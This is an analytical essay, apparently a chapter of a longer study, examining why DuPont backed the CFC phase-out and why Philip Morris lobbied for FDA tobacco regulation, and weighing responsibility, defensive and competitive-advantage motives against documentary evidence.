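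In February 1988 three US senators asked DuPont to keep its 1975 promise and stop making CFCs. Heckert, by then chairman, refused in early March. On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists convened by NASA, reported that ozone had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent over parts of the northern hemisphere, and by up to 6 percent in winter. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs, aiming to finish by the turn of the century.

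DuPont executives insisted that the panel's findings explained the reversal. Joseph Glas, who ran the Freon division, defended the decision that year in *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, whose summary attributes the company's changing position to the best available scientific information. Another official, Dwight Bedsole, told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the decision. Heckert recalled that the company "didn't hesitate to act" once hard evidence appeared.

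The speed of the decision favours this account, as does the fact that DuPont acted before it had to. The Montreal Protocol required only a 50 percent cut, and the head of the EPA did not call for a complete phase-out until September 1988, as the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported. DuPont later told Congress that it had committed to a phase-out more than two years before governments agreed on one in London. Most of its customers were still arguing that the Montreal limits were enough.

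The findings showed that ozone was also disappearing over places where hundreds of millions of people lived, and much sooner than the models had predicted. DuPont had regarded the hole as a peculiarity of Antarctic weather, but it could no longer believe that the rest of the world had decades to spare.

Maxwell and Briscoe reply that DuPont made the important decision in 1986, when it moved decidedly towards substitutes. If so, Bedsole may have been telling the truth about that week, because the company had already worked out the commercial consequences. Maxwell and Briscoe add that DuPont knew the panel's report would speed up regulation, and that customers would take its announcement as a signal to hurry their own plans. The company's head of external affairs also argued that if DuPont delayed, a competitor would announce first and take the credit. An ICI representative thought the announcement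 unremarkable, since it had been clear for some time that CFCs would eventually be phased out.

McFarland was the only industry scientist on the Ozone Trends Panel, so one of DuPont's own experts was helping to assess the evidence when Heckert refused the senators' request. Heckert may not have known the panel's findings, since its members may have had to keep them confidential. But he did know that scientists had confirmed the cause of the ozone hole the previous November, which seems to count as credible evidence of a threat under the 1975 pledge.

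### How good is DuPont's account?

DuPont's claim that it followed the science is strongest for March 1988 and weakest for the years around 1980. The company responded to scientific news, relaxing when estimates of ozone loss fell and acting when losses appeared over the northern hemisphere. It paid for research, employed serious atmospheric scientists and acted on their advice. A firm that cared only about profit could have disputed the evidence for several more years, as some of DuPont's customers did.

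DuPont's reading of the science always suited its business. The company stressed uncertainty while it had no substitutes for CFCs to sell, then warned of the danger of delay after it had committed itself to substitutes. In 1991 its executives urged the EPA to speed up the phase-out. The evidence that CFCs damage the ozone layer had become much stronger by then, so the change was not necessarily cynical.

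HCFCs are a better test because in their case the science conflicted with DuPont's interests. HCFCs are chemically similar to CFCs and still contain chlorine, but they do less damage to ozone. HFCs contain no chlorine.

| Chemical family | Destroys ozone? | Warms the climate? | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Yes, severely | Yes, strongly | Original product |
| HCFCs | Yes, but much less | Yes | Temporary substitute |
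| HFCs | Hardly at all | Yes, often strongly | Longer-term substitute |

DuPont and ICI had access to the same science but asked for different rules on CFC substitutes, depending on what they planned to sell. DuPont invested in both HCFCs and HFCs, and hoped to meet as much as 40 percent of future CFC demand with HCFCs. When environmental groups proposed banning many HCFCs, it lobbied to keep them. ICI relied more on HFCs and told the British government that an early switch to HFCs was feasible. Falkner observes that the United States and Europe then almost exchanged roles. The Americans, who had led the campaign for CFC limits, tried to protect HCFCs, while most European governments came to favour ending their use earlier.

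DuPont had an environmental argument for HCFCs. Users who feared that regulators would soon ban the substitute might keep using CFCs, which were far worse. By 1991, the company also accepted that governments should restrict the most damaging HCFCs. Still, the contrast with ICI suggests that commercial interests strongly influenced how much ozone depletion each company thought acceptable.

Profit alone cannot explain why DuPont changed its mind in 1986, because substitutes would also have been more expensive than CFCs, and perhaps more profitable, in 1980, when DuPont opposed regulation. The explanation must also include the ozone hole, the growth in CFC use and the renewed threat of regulation, as Maxwell and Briscoe's does. Most likely, science and politics made the end of CFCs probable, and the prospect of profitable substitutes made DuPont willing to bring it forward. Concern about the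 harm may have contributed too, but DuPont never had to choose between that concern and a large part of its income.

#### The ethics of waiting for proof

Brigitte Smith's *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995* (1998) treats the company's decisions as a problem in business ethics. Much of that problem concerns the standard of proof in the 1975 pledge.

The promise left the public to bear the risk while scientists looked for proof. This matters more for CFCs than for most products because they stay in the atmosphere for decades. By the time anyone could measure the damage, the CFCs that would cause much of the future damage were already in the atmosphere.

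Heckert instead emphasised DuPont's responsibility to consider trade-offs and costs in environmental decisions, including those about CFCs, according to the Science History Institute's summary of its interview with him. He had a good case, since refrigeration keeps food and medicine safe and an abrupt ban would have done harm. But weighing costs properly means counting harms that are possible but unproven. If there is a 20 percent chance that a product will do $50 billion of damage, the expected damage is $10 billion, and replacing the product for $5 billion is worthwhile long before anyone can prove the harm. By Heckert's own standard, DuPont should have continued its research on substitutes through the early 1980s. The research would have cost little compared with the potential damage, and it would have shortened the five-year wait that the company announced in 1986.

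### What happened to the market

The phase-out went much faster than DuPont had wanted. In London in 1990, governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000. Two years later in Copenhagen, they brought the date for industrialised countries forward to 1996, and the United States chose the end of 1995.

DuPont planned to stop making CFCs even earlier, in 1994, but carmakers objected. About 140 million American cars had air conditioning systems that used CFCs, and their owners would have faced much higher repair bills. The US government asked DuPont to continue production for another year. The German company Hoechst became the first chemical company to stop making CFCs, in 1994. Like DuPont, it had little to lose, since CFCs had accounted for only about 0.5 percent of its sales in the late 1980s.

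Congress also taxed CFCs to capture part of the windfall that regulation created for producers. When regulation reduces the supply of a product, its price rises, and producers earn more on whatever they may still sell. Maxwell and Briscoe attribute the tax to the 1990 Clean Air Act Amendments, but it probably came from a budget law that Congress passed in late 1989. The 1990 amendments did restrict HCFCs, and included an eventual ban on HCFC-22, then the most widely used substitute.

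The chemical companies did better in international talks. The London agreement did not require them to license their technology to developing countries, although richer countries set up a fund to help those countries pay for the change. In 1995 governments set 2020 as the date for industrialised countries to stop using HCFCs, but allowed supplies for existing equipment to continue for another ten years. Environmental groups had wanted an earlier date, and Falkner regards the outcome as a victory for producers and their customers in refrigeration.

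DuPont's largest miscalculation was about customers who did not want a replacement chemical. Electronics companies used CFC-113 to clean circuit boards, and many people expected it to be the hardest CFC to replace. In January 1988 the telephone company AT&T announced that a water-based method worked as well. Other companies changed their soldering so that the boards needed no cleaning. The environmental manager of one large electronics firm told researchers that the firm had preferred "moving at our own pace" to waiting for DuPont. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992, and DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business.

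European spray makers switched to hydrocarbons, which were cheaper than HCFCs. In Germany, Greenpeace persuaded a nearly bankrupt refrigerator manufacturer to use hydrocarbons, and within a few years 90 percent of the household refrigerators sold there used them. Andersen and colleagues report that by 2017 only 15 percent of the applications that had once used ozone-depleting substances had switched to HFCs or similar chemicals. In the rest, users had turned to different technologies, reduced leaks or done without.

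Scholars differ on whether DuPont benefited overall. Maxwell and Briscoe think the major producers gained substantially from international regulation. Falkner calls regulation a second-best outcome for companies that had fought it for ten years, lost a profitable niche and then had to pay for new technology. This disagreement has limited bearing on DuPont's motives, because in 1986 the company could not know how quickly its customers would find other solutions. It may have acted in the hope of larger profits than it made.

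### Whether the ozone layer is recovering

Governments have ended about 99 percent of the production of ozone-depleting substances controlled by the Montreal Protocol. The ozone layer responds slowly because old emissions take a long time to disappear. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have declined since about 2000 by roughly a third relative to their levels before the hole appeared.

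The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to progress. WMO (2026) reports that the 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, with an average area of 9.6 million square miles, more than twice that of the United States. The US weather and ocean agency, NOAA (2026), attributes its size to an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica. A NASA scientist estimated that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had been as abundant as in 2000.

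An international scientific assessment in 2022 projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The full version of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research suggesting that recovery could take up to a decade longer because of spacecraft debris and leaks of the ozone-depleting chemicals that factories still use as ingredients for other products.

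### The same bargain over HFCs

HFCs solved the ozone problem but added to global warming, since some of them trap thousands of times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide. DuPont and others knew early on that this might bring further regulation. McFarland, the DuPont scientist, later joined a team that estimated in 2007 how much the Montreal Protocol had already helped the climate, and in 2009 how much more limits on HFCs would help. Andersen and colleagues credit the 2009 study with motivating the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which extended the Montreal Protocol to HFCs. By WMO's count, 164 parties have ratified the amendment, and it should avoid up to 0.5 °C of warming by the end of the century.

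American manufacturers supported these limits, and by then they had another generation of substitutes to sell. DuPont had left the business in 2015, when it spun off its fluorochemicals division as Chemours. In 2020 Congress passed the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act with support from both parties. The act aims to cut HFC production and use by 85 percent by 2036. *EPA’s HFC delay tests Trump’s made in America agenda* (Chemnick, 2026) attributes the unusual agreement partly to the fact that companies that make alternative coolants are scattered across the country.

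In May 2026 the EPA relaxed one of the main rules under the act. Supermarkets and cold-storage warehouses had faced deadlines in 2026 and 2027 to stop buying new equipment that uses HFCs, and the agency gave them another five or six years. It said the change would save $976 million by 2050. In that estimate, the agency fully counted the savings from cheaper equipment, but not the losses of manufacturers that had prepared for the original dates.

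Those manufacturers objected strongly. HillPhoenix, which makes supermarket refrigeration that uses carbon dioxide, had tripled its workforce at a factory in Georgia. John Hurst represents manufacturers through the successor to the group that DuPont helped organise in 1980. He told Chemnick that the delay would let foreign companies keep selling old equipment in America. "You're punishing those companies that did invest," he said. Solstice Advanced Materials, which makes HFC alternatives, was more flexible and suggested shorter extensions.

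In June some of their trade allies, the distributors' group HARDI and two contractors' associations, announced a court challenge to parts of the new rule (HARDI, 2026). HARDI called the departure from the original deadlines "legally flawed, economically reckless" (Slone, 2026, *HVACR Trade Groups Challenge EPA Refrigerant Rule in Federal Court*). In July the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, also filed a challenge, and California and 17 other states sued the next day (Chemnick, 2026, *California sues EPA over delayed climate-friendly coolant rule*).

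The act remains in force. Kurt (2026) reports in *SCOTUS Declines to Hear Refrigerant Case Seeking to Curb EPA Power* that the Supreme Court declined to review a ruling that upheld the way the EPA carries out the act.

The industry's support has outlasted the political pressure for the rule, unlike General Motors' support for fuel economy standards. The defence view explains the manufacturers' current position poorly, since the government has offered them a weaker rule and they are asking for the stricter one back. They give largely commercial reasons, saying that they have paid for new factories and products and want a rule that stops competitors from undercutting them with the old ones.

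## Philip Morris and FDA authority over tobacco

Philip Morris began asking for FDA regulation in 2000, while it was still in court trying to keep the agency from regulating tobacco. Unlike DuPont, which had replacements for CFCs in view when it asked for limits on them, Philip Morris had no safer product ready to replace cigarettes. Lawsuits later forced the tobacco companies to release millions of internal documents, so outsiders know more about its reasons than about those of most firms that have asked for regulation.

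### The fight over the 1996 rule

In August 1996 the FDA issued a rule to reduce smoking among children. According to *FDA Tobacco Regulation* (2009), a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress, the rule prohibited sales to anyone under 18, free samples, and vending machines in places open to children. It also banned brand sponsorship of sporting events and restricted advertising in magazines with many young readers to black text on a white background.

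Congress had never explicitly given the FDA power over tobacco, so the agency relied on its authority over drugs and medical devices. It reasoned that nicotine is an addictive drug and that a cigarette is a device for delivering it. But drug law allows only products that are safe and effective, and cigarettes are not safe. Philip Morris and other manufacturers sued. Philip Morris objected that the FDA, if it had this authority, would have to ban cigarettes. A trial judge largely sided with the agency in 1997. An appeals court reversed the decision in 1998, and on 21 March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled five to four for the companies.

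Philip Morris changed its position on FDA regulation a few weeks before the Supreme Court struck down the agency's 1996 tobacco rule. *Thank You for Regulating* (Barker 2009) cites company notes from 23 February 2000 that support "sensible regulation" by the FDA. By the end of that month, an executive had told the New York Times that the company was open to some regulation. Philip Morris continued to lobby for a law for nine years after the ruling, which suggests that the 1996 rule was not its only concern.

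### The internal documents

Mark Berlind, a Philip Morris lawyer, set out the case for regulation in a 23-page memo dated 1 October 1998, according to Roll Call's *How Philip Morris, Tobacco Foes Tied the Knot* (2004). The company then still publicly opposed FDA authority. Berlind compared cigarettes with guns, alcohol, gambling and fatty food, and found no instance in which the government had let unelected officials ban such a product or order major design changes to make it less risky.

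Anne Landman, a researcher who specialises in tobacco documents, quotes much of the memo. Berlind wanted the government to ensure that manufacturers did not add to the existing dangers of smoking and to keep smokers informed of those dangers, while letting adults go on smoking. He warned that under existing drug law, FDA authority "could ultimately lead to a new Prohibition". A law written specially for cigarettes would protect the company from that outcome if it lost its court case. Glantz and colleagues suspect that the proposal was also meant to limit the company's liability when smokers fell ill, by giving the government the job of informing them.

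Philip Morris was also preparing its scientists. Tan, Kyriss and Glantz (2013), in *Tobacco Company Efforts*, found that in 1999 tobacco companies were preparing for regulation while publicly resisting it. That year the FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, how to assess cigarettes that might be less harmful. Philip Morris hired lawyers and lobbyists to follow the inquiry and offered the help of its own experts. The companies were pleased with the institute's 2001 report, although Tan and colleagues say the evidence cannot establish that the industry influenced the report's conclusions.

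The fullest account of Philip Morris's motives is a 2005 study by Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone, who searched an online library of industry documents. They concluded that the company supported regulation as part of a wider effort to repair its image, which was hurting its share price, political influence and employee morale. The company also hoped that regulation would help it in court.

Philip Morris had reason to worry about its reputation, legal claims and market value. Fortune magazine ranked it the second most admired American corporation in 1990 and 147th in 1997. In 1998 the four largest tobacco companies agreed to pay 46 states $206 billion to settle claims over the cost of smoking. According to Barker, Philip Morris lost $83 billion in market value in 1998 and 1999.

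Barker also draws on the 2005 study to explain the company's political reasoning. Executives thought regulation was inevitable and preferred to settle the terms while Republicans controlled Congress. To persuade Republicans who disliked regulation, they cited polls in which suburban swing voters favoured it. They criticised two early bills in public while gathering support for them in private, to avoid seeming to dictate to Congress.

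According to UCSF, some of Philip Morris's polls offered people a choice between two extremes, which made the public appear to support the company's position. The 63 percent of respondents who expected FDA regulation to lead people to believe cigarettes can be safe were predicting what others would believe, and may not have believed it themselves. The figure means that executives had evidence of this danger from their own research, but it does not prove that they wanted smokers to be misled.

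Philip Morris's consultants particularly emphasized the company's image. In March 2001 one consultant, John Brady, wrote to its Washington lobbyists that other tobacco companies would probably oppose FDA regulation, which he thought would let Philip Morris distinguish itself "as a good corporate citizen". By this reasoning, the company would gain more from supporting a law that its rivals opposed than from supporting one they all favored. Image may have mattered less to the company's executives than to its consultants.

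#### The task force on responsibility

Some people at Philip Morris asked whether the company could justify its business. *The Big Why* (McDaniel and Malone, 2012) analysed 150 documents about a task force that worked on corporate responsibility from late 2000. Mike Szymanczyk, the chief executive, sponsored the task force because he thought the company was out of line with society's expectations.

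The 23 members, senior employees and outside consultants, spent nine months trying to say what Philip Morris contributed to society. The answers they considered included making cigarettes less harmful, giving smokers pleasure, and apologising for the past. In April 2001 they drafted a statement of principles that committed the company to creating "social value as well as economic value". A later draft promised benefits for future generations. The version that employees received that October omitted both commitments but promised returns to the parent company.

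A private debate is usually better evidence of concern than an advertisement, but the task force's debate was less private than most, because a company lawyer reviewed all its documents and everyone knew that courts had been making such papers public. The members still seem to have found the question hard, and a company would not stage their failure to answer it. If the concern was real, it did not lead Philip Morris to sell fewer cigarettes. McDaniel and Malone conclude that the company ended up equating social value with profits for shareholders.

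### Nine years of negotiation

Early on, Philip Morris demanded protection from damages claims under state law. In 2000 its chief lobbyist, John Scruggs, saw a draft bill without that protection and told congressional staff that the company would do everything in its power to kill any bill like it, Barker reports.

In 2001 Philip Morris published its terms for FDA regulation in a white paper. It wanted the agency to regulate cigarettes as cigarettes, not as medical devices. Under its proposal, the FDA could order changes that made cigarettes less harmful, but only if adult smokers could still enjoy them. The company argued that federal standards would make policy more consistent and the industry's future more predictable. In September, company vice president Michael Pfeil used *The Time Is Right For Federal Regulation Of Cigarettes* (2001) to invite retailers, smokers and health groups to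 join the discussion.

The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, the leading American anti-tobacco lobby, was sceptical. Philip Morris said that the several bills before Congress did not differ significantly. In *If Philip Morris is Serious About FDA Regulation of Tobacco Products* (2002), the Campaign's president, Matthew Myers, asked why, if so, the company did not endorse the one that health groups preferred.

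Talks over a compromise collapsed in October 2003. Philip Morris said the health groups had insisted at the last minute that the FDA should be able to ban cigarettes. In *Tobacco Bill Negotiations Failed Due to Loopholes Sought by Tobacco Industry* (2003), Myers called this completely false and said his side had offered wording that would let only Congress impose a ban. He objected to other clauses in the draft, which would have stopped states from restricting tobacco marketing, weakened the 1996 rule, and given companies grounds to challenge orders to remove harmful substances. The draft also left the FDA without assured funding.

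Senator Mike DeWine quietly restarted the negotiations. Most health organisations would not deal with Philip Morris, and an American Lung Association official told Roll Call that it was still "an evil company". The Campaign's staff did talk to Philip Morris's lobbyists, by telephone and at least once in person, without telling their allies. Neither side liked to call the other, so intermediaries arranged the calls.

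Philip Morris had defeated the 1996 rule in court four years earlier, but it now agreed to stop opposing it. The Campaign accepted that only Congress could ban cigarettes or remove all their nicotine. Many health advocates disliked this concession, but the Campaign gave up little by making it, since Myers had already offered to leave a ban to Congress.

The company's support was not enough to pass the bill. In July 2004 the Senate attached it to a corporate tax bill, along with $10 billion for tobacco farmers. A committee of both houses then removed the FDA measure. The Senate passed it separately that October (Congressional Research Service, 2004), but the House did not. In July 2008 the House approved a similar bill by 326 votes to 102 (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of Tobacco Products*), but the full Senate never voted on it.

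By 2009 Democrats held the presidency and both houses of Congress. The House passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act in April by 298 votes to 112. Congress gave it final approval on 12 June, and President Obama signed it ten days later. He presented it as a victory over the industry's lobbyists. Timothy Carney pointed out in his Washington Examiner column *Obama teams with Philip Morris to beat ‘tobacco industry’* (2009) that Altria, Philip Morris's parent company, had spent $83 million of the industry's $155 million in lobbying since 2003. Those sums cover all of the companies' lobbying, not just lobbying on this bill.

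Some of that other lobbying fit less well with the company's new image. *Philip Morris Breaks Promise Not to Fight Smoke-Free Laws* (2007), published by the Campaign, accused the company of leading the opposition to smoke-free laws in Texas and Virginia after saying for two years that it no longer fought them. The Campaign was by then the company's partner on the FDA bill, so it had little reason to start a dispute without good grounds.

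### What was in the Act

Philip Morris got much of what it had asked for, but gave up two of its main demands.

| What Philip Morris wanted | In the 2009 Act? |
|---|---|
| Separate rules for cigarettes, outside drug law | Yes |
| No FDA power to ban cigarettes | Yes, and the FDA cannot reduce nicotine to zero |
| One set of product standards for the whole country | Yes |
| A way to advertise cigarettes that expose smokers to fewer toxins | Yes, if the FDA approves the claim first |
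| No design changes that would make cigarettes unacceptable to adult smokers | No |
| Protection from smokers' damages claims | No |

The Act does not limit the design changes the FDA can order, though the Congressional Research Service describes such a limit as a key requirement for the industry in earlier bills. The FDA may therefore order changes that produce a cigarette few smokers would want, provided it can show that the order protects public health. The Act also leaves state product liability law unchanged, although Scruggs had once threatened to kill any bill that did so.

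#### Old and new products

The Act requires FDA approval for new cigarettes but exempts, or "grandfathers", any product that was on the American market on 15 February 2007, the day sponsors introduced an earlier version of the bill.

The maker of a new tobacco product must show that selling it is appropriate for the protection of public health. The FDA considers the effect on nonusers as well as users, since a new product might attract people who would never have smoked. The Congressional Research Service found it difficult to imagine how an ordinary new cigarette could pass this test. A company can avoid this test by showing that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, or only a minor modification. During the Act's first 21 months, a company could begin selling a product as soon as it had claimed equivalence, without waiting for the FDA to agree.

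This is stricter than the Institute of Medicine had recommended in the report that pleased the industry. The institute would have let companies sell new cigarettes without approval if they made no health claims and certified that the new cigarettes were no more dangerous than similar products.

The bill's grandfather clause protected Marlboro, Camel and Newport equally. All the established companies stood to gain if new cigarettes had trouble reaching the market, so the clause cannot explain why Philip Morris supported the bill while the makers of Camel and Newport opposed it.

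#### Advertising and menthol

Advertising explains more of the split. The Act required the FDA to reissue the marketing limits from its 1996 rule and allowed it to add others as far as the First Amendment permits. It also banned words such as "light" and "mild", which many smokers wrongly took to mean that a cigarette was safer.

The Act banned flavours such as strawberry and chocolate but exempted menthol. Menthol cigarettes made up more than a quarter of cigarette sales by value, and over three-quarters of African American smokers used menthol brands. The exemption was widely seen as a concession to win Philip Morris's support. The National African American Tobacco Prevention Network left the coalition behind the bill over the exemption (*NAATPN Withdraws Support for FDA Tobacco Legislation*, 2008), and seven former US health secretaries asked Congress to ban menthol too. The sponsors replied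 that the FDA could still ban menthol later if the evidence justified it.

The menthol exemption protected Philip Morris's own sales, but Lorillard, which made the leading menthol brand, Newport, probably benefited most. A company intent on hurting its rivals would have let Congress ban menthol, so Philip Morris seems to have cared more about keeping its own customers.

#### States and fees

The Act bars states from setting their own standards for what goes into cigarettes. It lets them restrict or prohibit cigarette sales and returns some of the power over advertising that Congress took from them in the 1960s. Glantz and colleagues welcomed this but worried that federal pre-emption of product standards would block new ideas, such as regulating cigarette butts as toxic waste.

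Manufacturers pay for the FDA's tobacco work through fees that depend largely on market share, so the fees do little to disadvantage small competitors. The fees rose each year until 2019, when they reached $712 million. The Act does not adjust them for inflation after that, so the FDA's tobacco budget shrinks in real terms.

### The "Marlboro Monopoly Act"

Philip Morris sold 50.4 percent of American cigarettes in the last quarter of 2008. Reynolds and Lorillard together had about 38 percent, roughly three-quarters of which was Reynolds's. Reynolds called the bill to give the FDA authority over tobacco the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". In *Where There's Smoke, There's Ire*, a spokesman told Convenience Store News that the bill would take away many of Reynolds's ways to reach and compete for adult smokers.

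The argument is plausible, since limits on advertising favour a brand that smokers already know. But Barker notes that less advertising would probably also mean fewer smokers. If Americans buy 100 packs and Philip Morris sells 50 of them, raising its share to 53 percent would still leave it selling fewer packs once the total fell below about 94. Its savings on advertising might make up for the lost sales, but a market leader does not automatically gain from a rule that shrinks its market. Barker admits that he cannot fully explain why the companies disagreed.

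Berlind, by then a vice president at Altria, Philip Morris's parent company, said that supporting the bill would confirm Philip Morris as the most responsible cigarette maker as well as the largest. He predicted that other legitimate companies would come to see the benefits of FDA regulation. In a press release, the company said it supported the aim of preventing children from smoking and accepted that this might mean fewer adult smokers later. It also expected the FDA to act against counterfeit cigarettes. These reasonable commercial motives could explain Altria's support for the bill even if it had no plan to harm Reynolds.

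### Was it a good bargain for public health?

Health groups that supported the bill did so partly because smoking was killing more than 400,000 Americans a year. Cigarettes were exempt from basic consumer protection law, so manufacturers did not have to disclose what was in them. Congress had repeatedly rejected tobacco bills, and Scott Ballin, a former lobbyist for the American Heart Association, thought that advocates who held out for a perfect bill were "never going to get it".

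The Campaign could also point to what it had gained by leaving the talks in 2003. The Act restored the 1996 rule in nearly its original form, let states restrict marketing, and gave the FDA secure funding, all of which had been in dispute when the talks failed. But states still could not set product standards, a power the Campaign had also wanted them to have if the FDA never acted.

Glantz and colleagues replied that even a perfect law would help Philip Morris, because it would tend to preserve the existing market. They expected the company to use the words "FDA regulated" to rehabilitate its products. They also predicted years of lawsuits, because the FDA has to consider whether a standard is technically achievable and whether it would encourage a black market.

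Their sharpest criticism was of the FDA's scientific advisory committee on tobacco. The Act reserves three of the committee's 12 seats for the industry. Those three members cannot vote, and other FDA committees also have nonvoting industry members. But in 2006 a federal judge had ruled that Philip Morris and other companies violated federal racketeering law by deceiving the public about smoking. She also found that they had used their places on an earlier government working group to learn about its research on smoking and try to influence it. An appeals court upheld her ruling in May 2009, a few weeks before Congress passed the Act.

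Glantz and colleagues also thought the timing was wrong. The negotiators had settled the main terms when Republicans seemed likely to stay in power, and nobody reopened them after the 2008 election. This seems the best argument against the compromise. Philip Morris had wanted a law before Democrats took control, and in 2009 Democrats passed more or less the law it had negotiated in 2004. A stronger bill might have lost votes, but the large majority in the House suggests that it could have lost some and still passed there.

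Other critics doubted that the FDA should take on tobacco at all. Andrew von Eschenbach, who led the agency under President George W. Bush, warned that it had no expertise in ordinary tobacco products and that its involvement might lead people to think cigarettes were safe. Michael Siegel, a Boston University professor, predicted in *New Research Suggests FDA Tobacco Regulation Would Be Enormous Victory* (2005) that an FDA "stamp of approval" would make smoking seem less dangerous, that states would lose interest in paying for tobacco control, and that lawsuits against the companies would essentially end.

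### What has happened since

Thousands of Florida smokers and their families pursued claims against the companies, and juries kept awarding damages against Philip Morris for years after the Act. Siegel's prediction might have come true if the company had won the legal protection it originally wanted.

Reynolds, Lorillard and others sued over the marketing limits within three months, according to the Campaign's *RJR, Other Tobacco Companies Go To Court to Evade Regulation by FDA* (2009). Philip Morris did not join them. The courts upheld most of the limits but struck down the requirement for black text on a white background, so Reynolds could keep advertising Camel in colour. Lawsuits also kept the large pictorial warnings off cigarette packs, which still carried the old text warnings in 2025.

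Philip Morris later also sued the FDA. In 2015 it joined Reynolds and Lorillard in a suit over when a company needs approval to change a label, and in 2020 it challenged the pictorial warnings in court. It had never promised to accept every FDA decision, and it evidently could support the agency's authority while resisting particular uses of it.

#### Altria's cigarette business

Altria sold about 169 billion cigarettes in the United States in 2008 and fewer than 70 billion in 2024. CSP Daily News, a trade publication, reports that shipments fell another 7.9 percent in the last quarter of 2025 compared with a year earlier. But the company raised prices so much that its operating profit from smoked products, which now include cigars, roughly doubled.

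Philip Morris's share of the cigarette market slipped to about 46 percent by 2024. The investment research firm Zacks puts Marlboro's share in 2025 at 40.5 percent, down 1.2 points in a year as smokers switched to cheaper brands, but only slightly below its share when the Act passed. Reynolds was wrong to predict a monopoly but may have been right that Marlboro would be hard to displace. Marlboro had already led the market for decades under looser rules, so it might have kept its position without the Act.

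Reynolds did not fare badly either. It bought Lorillard in 2015 and acquired Newport, which it could do profitably because menthol was still legal.

#### E-cigarettes

The Act's clauses on new products mattered most for e-cigarettes, which had barely reached the American market in February 2007. When the FDA extended its authority to e-cigarettes in 2016, almost all of them counted as new and needed approval. Companies applied to sell millions of products, and by July 2025 the FDA had authorised 39.

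The first authorisation, in 2021, went to a Reynolds product. In 2015, Altria had drafted a proposal for Congress that would have exempted e-cigarettes already on sale, including its own. The 2007 cutoff date had not hindered Marlboro, but it was a serious obstacle to the company's newer products.

Altria has since obtained some approvals. In 2023 it bought NJOY, an e-cigarette company with FDA-authorised products. Altria's *2025 Annual Report* records that the FDA also authorised some of its on! PLUS nicotine pouches, which users place under the lip, and that other flavours were awaiting a decision.

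Most e-cigarettes on sale have no authorisation. Altria's chief executive, Billy Gifford, told investors that illicit products make up more than 70 percent of the category, and partly blamed the slow pace of FDA decisions. On the same call, transcribed in AllMind AI's *Altria Group Q4 2025 Altria Group Inc Earnings Call*, the company estimated that the United States had more than 20 million vapers and that smoke-free products now made up over half of the nicotine market. Altria has an interest in tougher action against these competitors, so its estimates may be too high. Still, the approval process has evidently restrained law-abiding companies more than sellers of illicit products.

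FDA enforcement may weaken. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids reported in August 2026 that a Justice Department decision had made it harder for the FDA to fine shops that sell unauthorised products. In late September the FDA said it was considering changes to how it reviews applications.

#### Menthol and nicotine

The FDA proposed a ban on menthol cigarettes in 2022, thirteen years after the sponsors said the Act would allow one. The Biden administration delayed it, and the Trump administration withdrew it in January 2025.

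Massachusetts and California have gone further by prohibiting the sale of menthol cigarettes. Federal courts rejected the industry's argument that the Act prevented California from doing so. A state can ban shops from selling menthol cigarettes, even though it cannot require companies to make cigarettes without menthol. Federal pre-emption has therefore been a smaller obstacle than Glantz and colleagues feared. Philip Morris and Reynolds funded a campaign to overturn the California law, which voters upheld in 2022.

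In January 2025 the FDA also proposed to cut the nicotine in cigarettes by about 95 percent, to a level that should no longer cause or sustain addiction. The Act bans reducing nicotine to zero, but the proposal would leave about 5 percent. It would take effect two years after the FDA made it final, so it could not affect cigarettes sold by the end of 2026. If it takes effect, it could end Altria's cigarette business in its current form, through a power the company spent nine years helping to create.

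#### How much credit the Act deserves for the fall in smoking

Federal surveys found that 24.7 percent of American adults smoked in 1997, 20.6 percent in 2009 and about 11 percent in 2023. Smoking fell about twice as fast after the Act as before it. At the earlier pace, about 16 percent of adults would have smoked in 2023. The difference of five percentage points is the combined effect of everything that changed after 2009, including much besides the Act.

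The federal tax on cigarettes rose by 62 cents a pack in April 2009, two months before the Act. Many states also raised their own cigarette taxes and banned smoking in more places. The Act did not let the FDA raise the minimum age for buying tobacco above 18, but Congress raised it to 21 in December 2019, with Altria's support.

E-cigarettes are another likely cause of the decline in smoking. Some smokers switched to them, and smoking among high school students fell from about 17 percent in 2009 to under 2 percent in 2024, while many teenagers took up vaping. This is awkward for the Act's supporters because most of these e-cigarettes reached the market without the approval that the Act requires.

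The Act probably did some good by limiting flavours, sponsorship and sales to children. It did less about misleading labels than it might have, because Philip Morris renamed Marlboro Lights as Marlboro Gold and smokers could easily tell it was the same cigarette. Health groups most valued the FDA's power to change the cigarette itself. The FDA has not yet used that power to reduce nicotine or remove menthol, so neither change can have contributed to the decline.

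## What evidence can tell the motives apart

A firm that asks for regulation may praise a rule, cite safety and offer to help write the bill whether it wants to reduce harm, weaken competitors or avoid a stricter law. The useful evidence is conduct that would be expected under one of these motives but not another.

### Where the three views part

Timing is most informative when a firm speaks early, because late support leaves all three explanations open. On the responsibility view, a firm should ask for a rule soon after learning of the harm, even if no legislator is interested. On the defence view, it should wait until a stricter rule looks likely. On the advantage view, it should act at almost the same time as on the defence view, because lobbying for a rule wastes money until someone might pass it. Kennard points out that when President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol on climate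 change, nearly all the lobbying came from the treaty's opponents, and she found no sign of significant pressure from firms that might have gained.

Evidence about who would pay for a rule is useful mainly for ruling out competitive advantage as a motive. A firm cannot expect an advantage if the rule would cost it as much as its competitors, it has no substitute to sell and it faces no new entrants. But a firm may support a rule for other reasons even if its competitors would pay more.

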